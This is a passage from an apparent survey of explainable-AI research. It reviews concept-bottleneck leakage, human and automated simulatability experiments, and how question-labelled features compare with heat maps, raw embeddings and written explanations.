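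He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made when every concept is set to its true value.

His main example uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model that also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to the readout identified the species 73 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for a model without leakage. The leaky model's concepts were almost equally accurate, and it benefited more from corrections. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap fell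 to 2.0. He concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. He doesn't try to refute the concern about accidental patterns, which he regards as a problem of neural networks in general.

The comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled numbers can together outweigh five large ones. The extra 25 points of accuracy must come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't contain. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim doesn't separate why the model named a species from why the bird belongs to it. An incomplete list can fully explain the model's choice if the readout uses only the displayed answers, even though it can't fully explain the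 bird's species. A person who wants to predict the model needs an explanation of its choice, and may get one even from a model that often misidentifies birds. His measures of interpretability come from the models themselves, so they don't show how well people can predict either model.

Saralajew and colleagues take a position in between. They accept that some leakage can be harmless, but want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the concepts. They also worry about users' corrections. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the readout learns to use it as evidence of the species. When a user looks at the beak and corrects the score, the readout then uses a fact about the beak as if it were evidence of the species. They didn't test corrections themselves, and Espinosa Zarlenga's results suggest that suitable training can keep corrections useful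 on average. But those results come from correcting scores to match the reference labels, which on CUB can include a striped breast that the user can't see.

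## Predicting the model from questions and answers

Researchers measure simulatability by asking people to predict what a model will do and counting how often they are right. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a paper on how to evaluate explanations, describes two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

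Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the second task in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They alter the input themselves and ask participants to predict the model's output, because this is easier to run on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. For example, the email from the first section scored −0.5 and got through. In the original task, a participant might answer that adding a request to open an attachment would get it flagged. In Hase and Bansal's task, the participant reads the email with that request already added and predicts whether the model will flag it. The correct prediction is that it will, because the new score is 0.5. More recent work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses their version.

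Both tasks give an accuracy. The benefit of an explanation is a difference between two accuracies, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, define it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's output, even where the model is wrong. In their experiments, Wiegreffe and colleagues had to score predictions against the correct answers instead, because adding noise often made their models' outputs break down. An explanation can raise that score by helping to solve the task, even if it reveals nothing about the model.

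### Controls for a fair test

People can often predict an accurate model's answers by working out the correct ones. To control for this, Hase and Bansal balanced their inputs so that, within each class, the model was right on half and wrong on half. Someone who always gave the correct answer would score 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, the model's prediction stayed the same for half of the altered inputs, so always answering "no change" would also score 50 per cent.

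Explanations can also give the output away. LIME, a popular method that the study tested, prints the model's predicted probability next to the features. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that asked people to predict the model on the same inputs that the explanations were about. In their own forward test, participants studied explanations of one set of inputs and made predictions about another. In the counterfactual test, the explanation was about the original input and the prediction about the altered one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, instead adjust the score for explanations that reveal the output. (This is a different kind of leakage from the extra information in concept probabilities.)

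The study had three other controls. Participants first saw the same examples without explanations, which gave a baseline for measuring the gain. They had to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method that applied to only a few easy cases would look better than it was. Everyone who worked with the same kind of data saw the same inputs.

The second control is awkward for question-labelled features because the answers and weights fully determine the output, so a complete display always reveals it. If people can see the display for the email they are asked about, the task tests whether they can do the addition. To test whether people have learned how the classifier works, researchers need to hide that display.

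### Few clear gains from five methods

Hase and Bansal ran their tests in person with undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected 2,166 responses in 39 test sessions, 1,103 in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. One small neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

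In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered versions of 16 or 32 inputs, first without explanations and then with them.

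The researchers compared five methods. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input, and the researchers displayed the five features it selected, with their weights. Anchor gives a rule, for example that the prediction is very likely when a certain word is present. The prototype method shows the known case that the model finds most similar, and the decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that flip the prediction. A composite display combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each response is counted twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

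| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant, those for LIME on income records and for the prototype method in the counterfactual test. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty. The study could also have missed useful gains, because the 95 per cent intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of the estimates.

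Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In the forward test, participants also had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some found difficult.

Of the five methods, LIME is the closest to a table of questions and weights, but its sum only approximates the model. In one test item, the original review called a film bittersweet and the model classed it as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "human events" with "devoid events", among other changes, and the model switched to negative. LIME had given none of its five words a weight above 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so anyone who trusted the sum would have expected no switch. That prediction would have been correct if the model were a weighted sum.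 Only 7 of 13 responses were right, and no method did better than before the explanations.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite display got the highest ratings on both kinds of data. On income records, the composite averaged 5.1 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal checked whether individual predictions in the counterfactual test were more likely to be right after a higher rating. They estimate that going from a rating of 4 to 5 changes expected accuracy by −2.9 to +5.2 points for reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 for records. These ranges are consistent with no link or a substantial one, since 5 points per step would add up over a seven-point scale. They are too wide to make a high rating good evidence that an explanation helps people predict.

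### Adding up answers and foreseeing them

With question-labelled features, "predicting the model" can mean two tasks. If the display shows the answers for the email at hand, the reader only has to add up the weights. If the reader has only the email and a general knowledge of the questions and weights, they also have to predict how the answerer will respond to each question. Someone who wonders whether a filter will block the email they are writing has the second task.

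Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested addition on its own. They asked 1,000 people recruited online to work through three small models by hand, and analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried properly. For the weighted sum, the screen listed two to five inputs, named a to e, with their weights and boxes for the intermediate results. Of the 930 participants, 592 (64 per cent) reached the right yes/no answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result would be the same if 27 per cent had calculated correctly and the rest had guessed.

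The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new verdict, with the earlier calculations still on the screen. On this second question, 62 per cent were right, and 46 per cent got both verdicts right. Slack and colleagues count this as evidence that weighted sums are interpretable, but their criterion was only that people do better than guessing.

A table of yes/no answers should be easier to use than what Slack's participants were given. They had to multiply weights by numbers such as −218 and put the total into a formula with an exponent. But their inputs were called a to e, so they had no reason to expect any input to push the result in a particular direction. Named features do create such expectations, and a model can contradict them. In the X-ray model, for example, air around the lung counted against a collapsed lung.

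People did better with decision trees, which are flow charts that test one input at a time. They got 77 per cent right on each task and 64 per cent on both. Accuracy fell as the path through the tree got longer. A tree needs no arithmetic, so it might be a better readout than a sum for a small set of questions.

Foreseeing the output is harder because readers can get the answers wrong. Suppose a reader and the answerer agree on each question with probability p, and their disagreements are independent. The probability that they agree on all m questions is pᵐ. With 90 per cent agreement per question, this gives:

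3 questions: 0.9³ = 0.73
6 questions: 0.9⁶ = 0.53
29 questions: 0.9²⁹ = 0.05

A reader would almost never match all 29 answers, but a mismatch matters only if it changes the prediction. In the email classifier, the bias is −0.8 and the weights are +1.5 for a deadline, +1.0 for an attachment and −1.2 for a routine update. Email C, from the first section, has the answers yes, no and yes. Email D has a deadline and an attachment and is not a routine update.

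| What the reader gets wrong | Reader's score for C | Reader's score for D |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.5, not flagged | 1.7, flagged |
| the deadline | −2.0, not flagged | 0.2, flagged |
| the attachment | 0.5, flagged | 0.7, flagged |
| the routine update | 0.7, flagged | 0.5, flagged |

Two of the three possible single mistakes lead to a wrong prediction for C, but none does for D. If we also count multiple mistakes, the reader would correctly predict the verdict on C 83 per cent of the time and on D 97 per cent. The chance of matching all three answers is 73 per cent for both.

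With 29 questions, the reader would get 2.9 answers wrong on average. If all the weights are the same size and mistakes are as likely to raise the score as to lower it, the reader's score would typically be off by about 1.7 times the size of one weight. An error that size doesn't change the predicted class when the score is far from zero, but it easily can when the score is close to zero. A well-calibrated classifier is also most often wrong on these borderline inputs.

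Disagreements are unlikely to be independent. A reader with a narrower idea of "routine" than the answerer may disagree with it on every question about routine matters. For the same average agreement, this clustering makes a perfect match more likely than the formula suggests, but the clustered mistakes may all push the score in the same direction.

### Predicting from words with known weights

A study can test how much of the difficulty lies in combining features by using features that nobody can dispute. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used a linear classifier that gives every word a weight and labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Anyone can see whether a word occurs in a review. The classifier was 88 per cent accurate, compared with about 60 per cent for people, so participants couldn't predict its labels well just by trying to work out which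 reviews were fake.

The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the linear classifier, and one of these saw words highlighted according to their weights. Participants guessed the classifier's verdict on a review, saw its output, and then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence. The confidence updated as they typed. After every two reviews, they did the same with a test review that had no highlights.

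The group with highlights guessed the verdict correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for the group without. Both are close to the 50 per cent expected from chance. The group with highlights did somewhat better at editing, lowering the classifier's confidence on the test reviews by 8.9 points, against 5.9 for the other group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 per cent level, but the interval they report for it includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0).

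They suggest that people can learn a few links between words and verdicts without understanding how everything combines. A result from another group fits this. These participants worked with BERT, an early language model, and saw highlights and the 20 strongest words for each verdict, both taken from a linear model that imitated BERT. On the test reviews, they lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, against 9.2 for people without explanations, but they guessed its verdicts no better (55.7 per cent against 57.1). A short list of features and their directions helped people push the output the way they wanted but didn't help them predict it.

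Neither group could see the weights while guessing, so memory may explain some of the failure. A hotel review also contains dozens of words, each with its own weight. Questions might be easier to remember, since one question about deadlines covers "by Friday", "within 24 hours" and many other phrases. But the reader has to judge what counts as a deadline.

### Answers to sub-questions as clues

The human test most like a list of questions and answers is in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, by Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022). They trained T5, a small language model by today's standards, on questions that take more than one step to answer. In one question, T5 had to name the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded a company called Ignite! Learning. The two sub-questions were who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who Neil Bush's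 mother is (Barbara Bush). They gave T5 the relevant passages, and it answered the main question and each sub-question separately.

T5 didn't use its answers to the sub-questions to answer the main question, so they can only serve as clues to its main answer. Across 676 questions, T5 got 85 per cent of the sub-questions right when its main answer was right, and 64 per cent when it was wrong.

Fifty people recruited online judged 100 questions, half of which T5 had answered correctly. Every participant did a fifth of the questions in each of five conditions:

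| Shown along with the main question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| T5's answer | 58.2 |
| T5's answer and the sub-questions | 56.6 |
| T5's answer, the sub-questions and T5's answers to them | 63.5 |
| The sub-questions and T5's answers to them | 53.1 |
| The sub-questions, T5's answers to them and the source passages | 57.0 |

Participants in Xie and colleagues' experiment predicted whether T5's main answer would be correct, and in three of the conditions they could already see that answer. The test is therefore closer to spotting errors than to predicting an output, although the researchers call it a simulatability experiment.

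Adding the sub-questions and their answers to T5's main answer raised accuracy by 5.3 points, a statistically significant gain. The sub-questions on their own didn't help. Participants may have just compared the answers. In the Bush example, the last sub-answer is the same as the main answer, and a difference would have been a warning. This would also explain why accuracy dropped almost to chance when the main answer was hidden. Comparing answers is a useful skill, but it is different from combining them according to weights.

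Even with the sub-answers, people trusted T5 too much. The published figures imply that people recognised about 45 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with about 33 per cent when they saw only the main answer. They accepted more than 80 per cent of its right answers in both conditions.

The gain also depended on good sub-questions. In the first experiment, another language model had written a high-quality set using task-specific hints. Xie and colleagues then recruited 30 new participants and tested sub-questions from three existing systems on 60 of the 100 questions. Accuracy was 58.3 per cent with ModularQA, 57.7 with DecompRC and 53.1 with ONUS. The best of these is about the same as the accuracy with T5's main answer alone in the first experiment, although the comparison is rough because the second experiment used different participants and fewer questions.

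Another 30 people ranked the sub-questions from the four sources, including T5's answers, by how well-formed, relevant and informative they were. They put the high-quality set first and ModularQA second, in line with the prediction accuracies. But they generally ranked ONUS above DecompRC, although people had predicted T5's correctness significantly better with DecompRC. A designer who used such rankings to choose between these two systems would therefore have picked the less useful one. DecompRC produced clumsy phrases, and over half of the informativeness rankings put it last.

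### Recognising concepts in photographs

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports an experiment in which 125 participants looked at photographs of scenes such as shops and hotel rooms and chose the scene type they thought the model had predicted. Before choosing, three groups used checklists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts to tick the ones they could see. As they ticked, the screen updated a score for each of four scene types, using a weighted sum of the concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene type.

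The weighted sum imitated the model's predictions and could have disagreed with them, so the researchers used only photographs on which the two agreed. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), the conference version of the paper, anyone who identified every concept correctly was guaranteed to see the highest score next to the right scene type. The supplement also reports that 50 people saw the 32-concept list and 25 saw each of the other displays. People with the longest list saw five photographs instead of ten, because the full set took too long and overwhelmed them.

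| Display | Median time per photograph (seconds) | Share of present concepts recognised (%) | Output accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example photographs | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

For the concept lists, a computer worked out the scene type from the weighted sum of the concepts each person had ticked. The researchers based output accuracy on that result rather than on the scene type the person chose. The whole shortfall from 100 per cent therefore comes from differences between people's judgements of what is in the photograph and the reference labels.

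As the list grew, people recognised a smaller share of the concepts. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32. Yet output accuracy hardly changed. This may be because many mistakes don't affect the result, as with email D, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Participants predicted slightly more accurately with the concept lists than with the example photographs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If these describe differences between participants, the gap of 4.8 points between 8 concepts and the examples has a standard error of about 8 points. Every group received some explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people could have guessed from the photograph alone. With four scene types to choose from, a random guess would be right 25 per cent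 of the time.

In a second part, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the length they preferred. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33 per cent), followed by 8 (28 per cent) and 32 (21 per cent). Only 6 per cent chose 64. Some participants wanted the most accurate explanation whatever its length, while others felt that the extra accuracy wasn't worth the extra length.

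The researchers describe 32 concepts as an upper bound and recommend using fewer. This limit is based on participants' preferences. Nobody had to use the 64-concept explanation, which was only an option in the second part, and output accuracy did not fall sharply at 32 concepts. Other people might have different preferences. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer list.

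### How well people combine the answers

These experiments give little support to the premise that people can combine answers as the readout does. The two closest to question-labelled features don't test it, because the computer did the sum in the photograph study and the T5 study didn't involve one. In the most direct test, by Slack and colleagues, people who could see all the numbers were right only 64 per cent of the time. People would probably do better with yes/no answers, at least on a short list. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people could simulate a linear model of property prices with two features but failed with eight.

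The best evidence in favour of question-labelled features is the 11-point improvement with LIME on income records. Every income record has the same named features, such as education or age, whereas the words differ from one film review to the next. Question-labelled features would make texts more like records, because the same questions apply to every text. This may be the best argument for expecting them to work better than weights on words, but it relies on one significant result among twenty.

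A designer can avoid the problem for any displayed input by showing the total, as the photograph study did. People who want to predict the model's output before it has answered the questions still need their own idea of how the features combine, though an approximate one may be enough. People who saw a list of BERT's strongest words, without exact weights, changed its output far more than people without the list.

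## Question labels compared with raw vectors, heat maps and bare predictions

Giving one group the questions and answers and another group the embedding they replaced would show very little about whether the labels help people understand the model. The embedding is hundreds of unnamed numbers, which nobody can use, so the first group would do better with almost any labels, and might do so even with labels that described the model badly. A question such as "Does it set a deadline?" reminds people to look for a deadline, which helps them work out the correct answer. An accurate model usually gives that answer too, so people could predict its output without understanding how it works.

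Raw numbers might even make people worse at predicting a model's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, describes a test in which people studied five examples of an image classifier's behaviour and then predicted its output for seven new images. One group got no explanations. A control group got maps of what stands out to the eye in each image, which contain no information about the classifier. The control tested whether explanations help simply by making people more engaged in the task. People with these maps predicted worse than people with no explanations. If a column of raw numbers distracts people in the same way, a question list could lead to better predictions than raw numbers do without improving on no explanation at all.

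People who work with embeddings rarely read the numbers. They look at which texts the embedding places close together, so comparing question labels with a list of neighbouring texts would be fairer than comparing them with raw vectors. In the photograph experiment from the previous section, example photographs did almost as well as concept checklists.

### Baselines that could embarrass an explanation

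A more informative baseline is a group that sees the model's predictions without explanations. In studies where participants use a model's advice, this group gets only the advice. In studies where participants learn to predict the model, it studies the same inputs and outputs as the other groups. Without such a group, researchers can easily credit an explanation with a benefit that came from the prediction.

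*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) reports only a small gain from adding a saliency map to a model's prediction. Radiologists looked for air around the lung in chest X-rays, first with the prediction alone and then with the map as well. They found 211 of 330 cases with the prediction alone and 216 with the map added. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared stayed at 84 per cent. A comparison with unaided radiologists would have mixed the effect of the map with that of the prediction.

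The other useful baseline is a different explanation that takes equally long to read, because people who spend longer on a display may also spend longer on the input. But this baseline can't replace a group that sees no explanations, as an experiment in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows.

The researchers recruited 531 people online and kept the 465 who passed screening. Participants studied images with a classifier's outputs, and some groups also saw explanations. They then predicted the classifier's output for new images without explanations. ACE and CRAFT are established methods that find recurring visual patterns and present them as concepts. VisionLogic finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until a feature switches off, and highlights the part responsible. The table gives the average accuracy over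 three sessions, in per cent.

| Display | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Saliency map (control) | 63.0 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| ACE | 68.7 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| CRAFT | 60.5 | 89.4 | 78.5 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |

On the foxes, people shown VisionLogic's explanations scored about 4 to 5 points higher than those shown ACE's or CRAFT's, but people shown no explanation scored higher still. Without that last group, VisionLogic would have looked helpful. On huskies and wolves, where people had to find a bias in the classifier, VisionLogic beat every other condition by a statistically significant margin. On otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains over only ACE and CRAFT.

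These concepts are highlighted image regions without words, so the experiment provides little evidence about question labels. It does show that people can learn a lot about a classifier from such regions, perhaps because the designers checked that each region affected the feature it was supposed to explain.

### Learning about the replacement

When questions replace an embedding, people learn about the question-based features rather than the original embedding. CQG-MBQA is an unusually clear case because the small classifiers that answer its questions work from a conventional embedding, AnglE, and Sun and colleagues tested both CQG-MBQA and AnglE. Each score below is an average over seven collections of texts, on a scale where 100 is best.

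| Task | AnglE | CQG-MBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 85.93 | 77.60 |
| Document search | 60.00 | 30.30 |
| Grouping related texts | 42.11 | 35.48 |

CQG-MBQA's similarity score was 4.4 to 11.1 points lower than AnglE's on all seven collections. In document search, its average score was half of AnglE's, so the two must often rank documents differently.

Even equal scores wouldn't show that two models behave alike. Suppose people rank four pairs of texts from most similar (1) to least similar (4), and two models do the same:

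| Pair of texts | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Each model's ranking differs from people's by one place on two pairs, so D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. But the models' rankings differ from each other by one place on all four pairs, so D is 4 and their correlation is only 0.6. A person who had learned model A perfectly would be wrong about which pair model B ranks as most similar.

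More generally, if two models have correlations r and s with human ratings, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in this range:

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

On the STS Benchmark, one of the seven collections, AnglE's correlation was 0.891 and CQG-MBQA's was 0.827. The formula gives a range of 0.48 to 0.99 for the correlation between the two models, so their rankings could be nearly identical or quite different. Only a direct comparison of their outputs would show which.

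This also complicates experiments with people. If one group predicts the question-based model's outputs and another predicts the embedding-based model's, the result depends on the models as well as the displays. Suppose that, without explanations, people correctly predict an embedding-based email filter 80 per cent of the time and a question-based filter 70 per cent of the time, because the second filter makes more mistakes and is harder to predict. A question list that raises the second figure to 78 per cent has helped, even though the figure is still below 80. Each model therefore needs its own group without explanations, and researchers should compare the gains over those groups.

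If a company plans to keep its embedding-based filter, both groups should predict that filter's output. Every disagreement between the two models then counts against the question list.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

A heat map shows where in the input the evidence lies, while a question label describes what the evidence is. Both can fail on the same X-ray. For example, a classifier might be trained to detect air around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition by inserting a tube into the chest, so many of the positive training images contain a tube. The classifier could then learn to recognise the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

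On an X-ray of a treated patient, the heat map highlights the part of the chest that contains both the air and the tube. A doctor approves because the map is in the right place, even though the classifier got the correct answer by relying on the tube. A list showing a large weight beside the question "Is there a chest tube?" would reveal this.

But a list of questions only about the heart and lungs would leave out the tube. It might show a correct yes to "Is there air around the lung?" even if the answerer inferred this from the tube. Nothing on the list would make the doctor suspicious, whereas the heat map's bright patch would at least include the tube.

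An answer on the list can also be false. Sun and colleagues compared CQG-MBQA's classifiers with GPT-4o-mini on texts held out from training, and 26 per cent of the classifiers' yes answers were no in GPT-4o-mini's labels. A heat map can mark the wrong place, but it doesn't include a description of what is there, so people have to supply their own, and their descriptions may differ. In the user study for *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based saliency maps, 58 participants matched highlighted concepts to candidate explanations and described each recognisable concept in one or two words. The study used the similarity of these descriptions to measure how consistently participants understood a concept. It tested whether people recognised the concepts, which is easier than using them to predict a model's behaviour.

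### Heat maps turned into sentences

Question labels differ from heat maps in using words and in carrying different information. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) came close to testing the effect of words alone. They took saliency maps for a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, and turned them into sentences in two ways. One method filled fixed templates with the most important words. The other gave the text and the importance scores to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and asked it to write an explanation. They also showed the coloured text itself and, for film reviews, a set of words extracted by a separate system.

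Ten people with a background in computational linguistics each judged 340 explanations. For each one, they saw the text and one display, predicted BERT's output, and rated the display from 1 to 7. The texts were film reviews, with two possible labels, and news articles, with four.

| | Heat map | Extracted words | Template sentences | GPT-3.5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, correct predictions (%) | 90.8 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
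| Reviews that BERT got wrong (%) | 74.5 | 58.4 | 63.9 | 84.7 |
| News, correct predictions (%) | 79.8 | – | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| News that BERT got wrong (%) | 70.2 | – | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| Reviews, ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News, ease of understanding | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

The template sentences are the best test of whether putting an explanation into words helps by itself, because they contain no information beyond the heat map. People predicted no better with them than with the heat map, and about 11 points worse on the reviews that BERT got wrong. A template sentence mentions only some of the review's words, while the heat map shows all of them.

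The GPT-3.5 sentences did best on reviews, but they may have revealed the model's output. Although Feldhus and colleagues deleted the predicted label and close synonyms from the explanations, one still contained the sentence "These words are associated with positive emotions and experiences", which makes it fairly obvious that BERT classified the review as positive. Such associations can't fully explain the result, because they appeared in 90 per cent of the news explanations and only 48 per cent of the review explanations, yet the GPT-3.5 sentences gave the lowest accuracy on news.

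GPT-3.5's sentences also described the heat map unreliably. In one case it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". On reviews, where "negative" is also the name of a label, it interpreted negative importance scores correctly only 72.5 per cent of the time. Participants still rated its sentences the most helpful and the easiest to understand on both reviews and news, even though they predicted worst with them on news. Tests of question labels are likely to face the same risk, since fluent questions are pleasant to read whether or not they describe the model well.

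No group predicted BERT's answers from the text alone, so the experiment can't show whether any of the displays helped. Participants could often have predicted the answers without a display, since most people can tell whether a film review is positive and BERT usually can too. With only ten participants, the differences of two or three points on the full sets are also weak evidence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* returned to verbalised importance scores in 2026 with newer models, but used a language model instead of human readers.

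### Noticing a cue that nobody mentioned

The chest tube is a spurious cue, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find such cues. They trained image classifiers after adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to pictures of one class. They counted a classifier as defective if adding the cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

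In the human study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. They compared four displays: a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, concept scores from TCAV, the training images that most influenced a prediction, and predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

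| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the displays works when people don't know what to look for. That may slightly understate how much saliency maps and concept scores help. Without a warning, people who saw either one rated the sound model 4 and the defective one 3, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, and a cautious company would want a clearer signal. The ratings are also noisy, since people who were warned but saw only predictions preferred the defective model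 to the sound one.

The warning mattered because TCAV scores only the concepts that someone thought to test. The user chooses a concept, such as floppy ears, and collects images that show it. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate those images from others by the model's internal values, then measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to the concept. In a separate automatic analysis, the researchers looked at models that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The concept scores showed no detectable difference between a sound model and one that relied on the tag, unless the researchers tested the tag itself. TCAV was also poor at detecting reliance on the blurred background, even when they tested for it directly.

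The saliency maps had the opposite problem, because they marked the tag even when the model didn't use it. The researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. On the dog pictures, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 for the defective models and 0.73 for the sound ones. Someone who saw a bright patch on the tag would have had little basis for deciding whether the model was defective. TCAV didn't produce false alarms of this kind.

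Like TCAV, a question list can miss cues that nobody thought to include. If fraudulent emails in the training data happen to have two spaces after each full stop, a list about deadlines, attachments and routine updates won't cover this, though the spaces might still influence the answers. The warning would probably help here too, because a person who suspects a cue can add a question about it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence comes from an automatic score, which can show that a cue is present in the explanations, but a person may still miss it.

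### Text and heat maps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), the largest direct comparison of words with heat maps, tested 85 doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with a finding, such as pneumonia, suggested by an AI model. They saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a saliency heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. For each X-ray, they said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions at 70 per cent and told participants that each condition used a different model, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

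Written explanations on their own led people to agree too readily with wrong suggestions. Adding a saliency map reduced this, and the combination was the most useful display overall. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. When a suggestion was wrong, a largely correct explanation made people more likely to accept it. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants agreed after seeing explanations that the radiologists had rated highly.

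The design has the baseline that the sentence experiment lacked, and the participants resemble the people who would use such a system. But free text differs considerably from a question list. The model wrote each explanation after choosing the finding, so the text mostly presents evidence for that finding. A list with weights also shows answers that count against the prediction, as "routine update" does in the email classifier. Seeing those answers might make people more critical, but Kayser and colleagues did not test such a display.

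More recent work has combined concepts with heat maps rather than comparing them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), for example, participants made fewer corrections to a model's concepts when they also had saliency maps. The paper suggests that people may have already learned what they wanted to know about the model from the maps, but they may instead have become less inclined to check the concepts.

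## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few displays, but a designer of question lists might want to compare fifty. Some researchers therefore replace the human reader with a program, usually a language model. They call the program a simulator and the method automated simulatability.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, divide the test into three phases and compare the result with a baseline:

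1. The simulator gets a description of the task, and possibly a general explanation of the model, such as the email classifier's questions and weights.
2. It gets example inputs with the model's outputs, and possibly an explanation of each output.
3. It predicts the model's outputs for new inputs, without seeing explanations of them.
4. The researchers repeat the test with no explanations at all and calculate the gain in accuracy, as they would with people.

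### Agents that learn from the display

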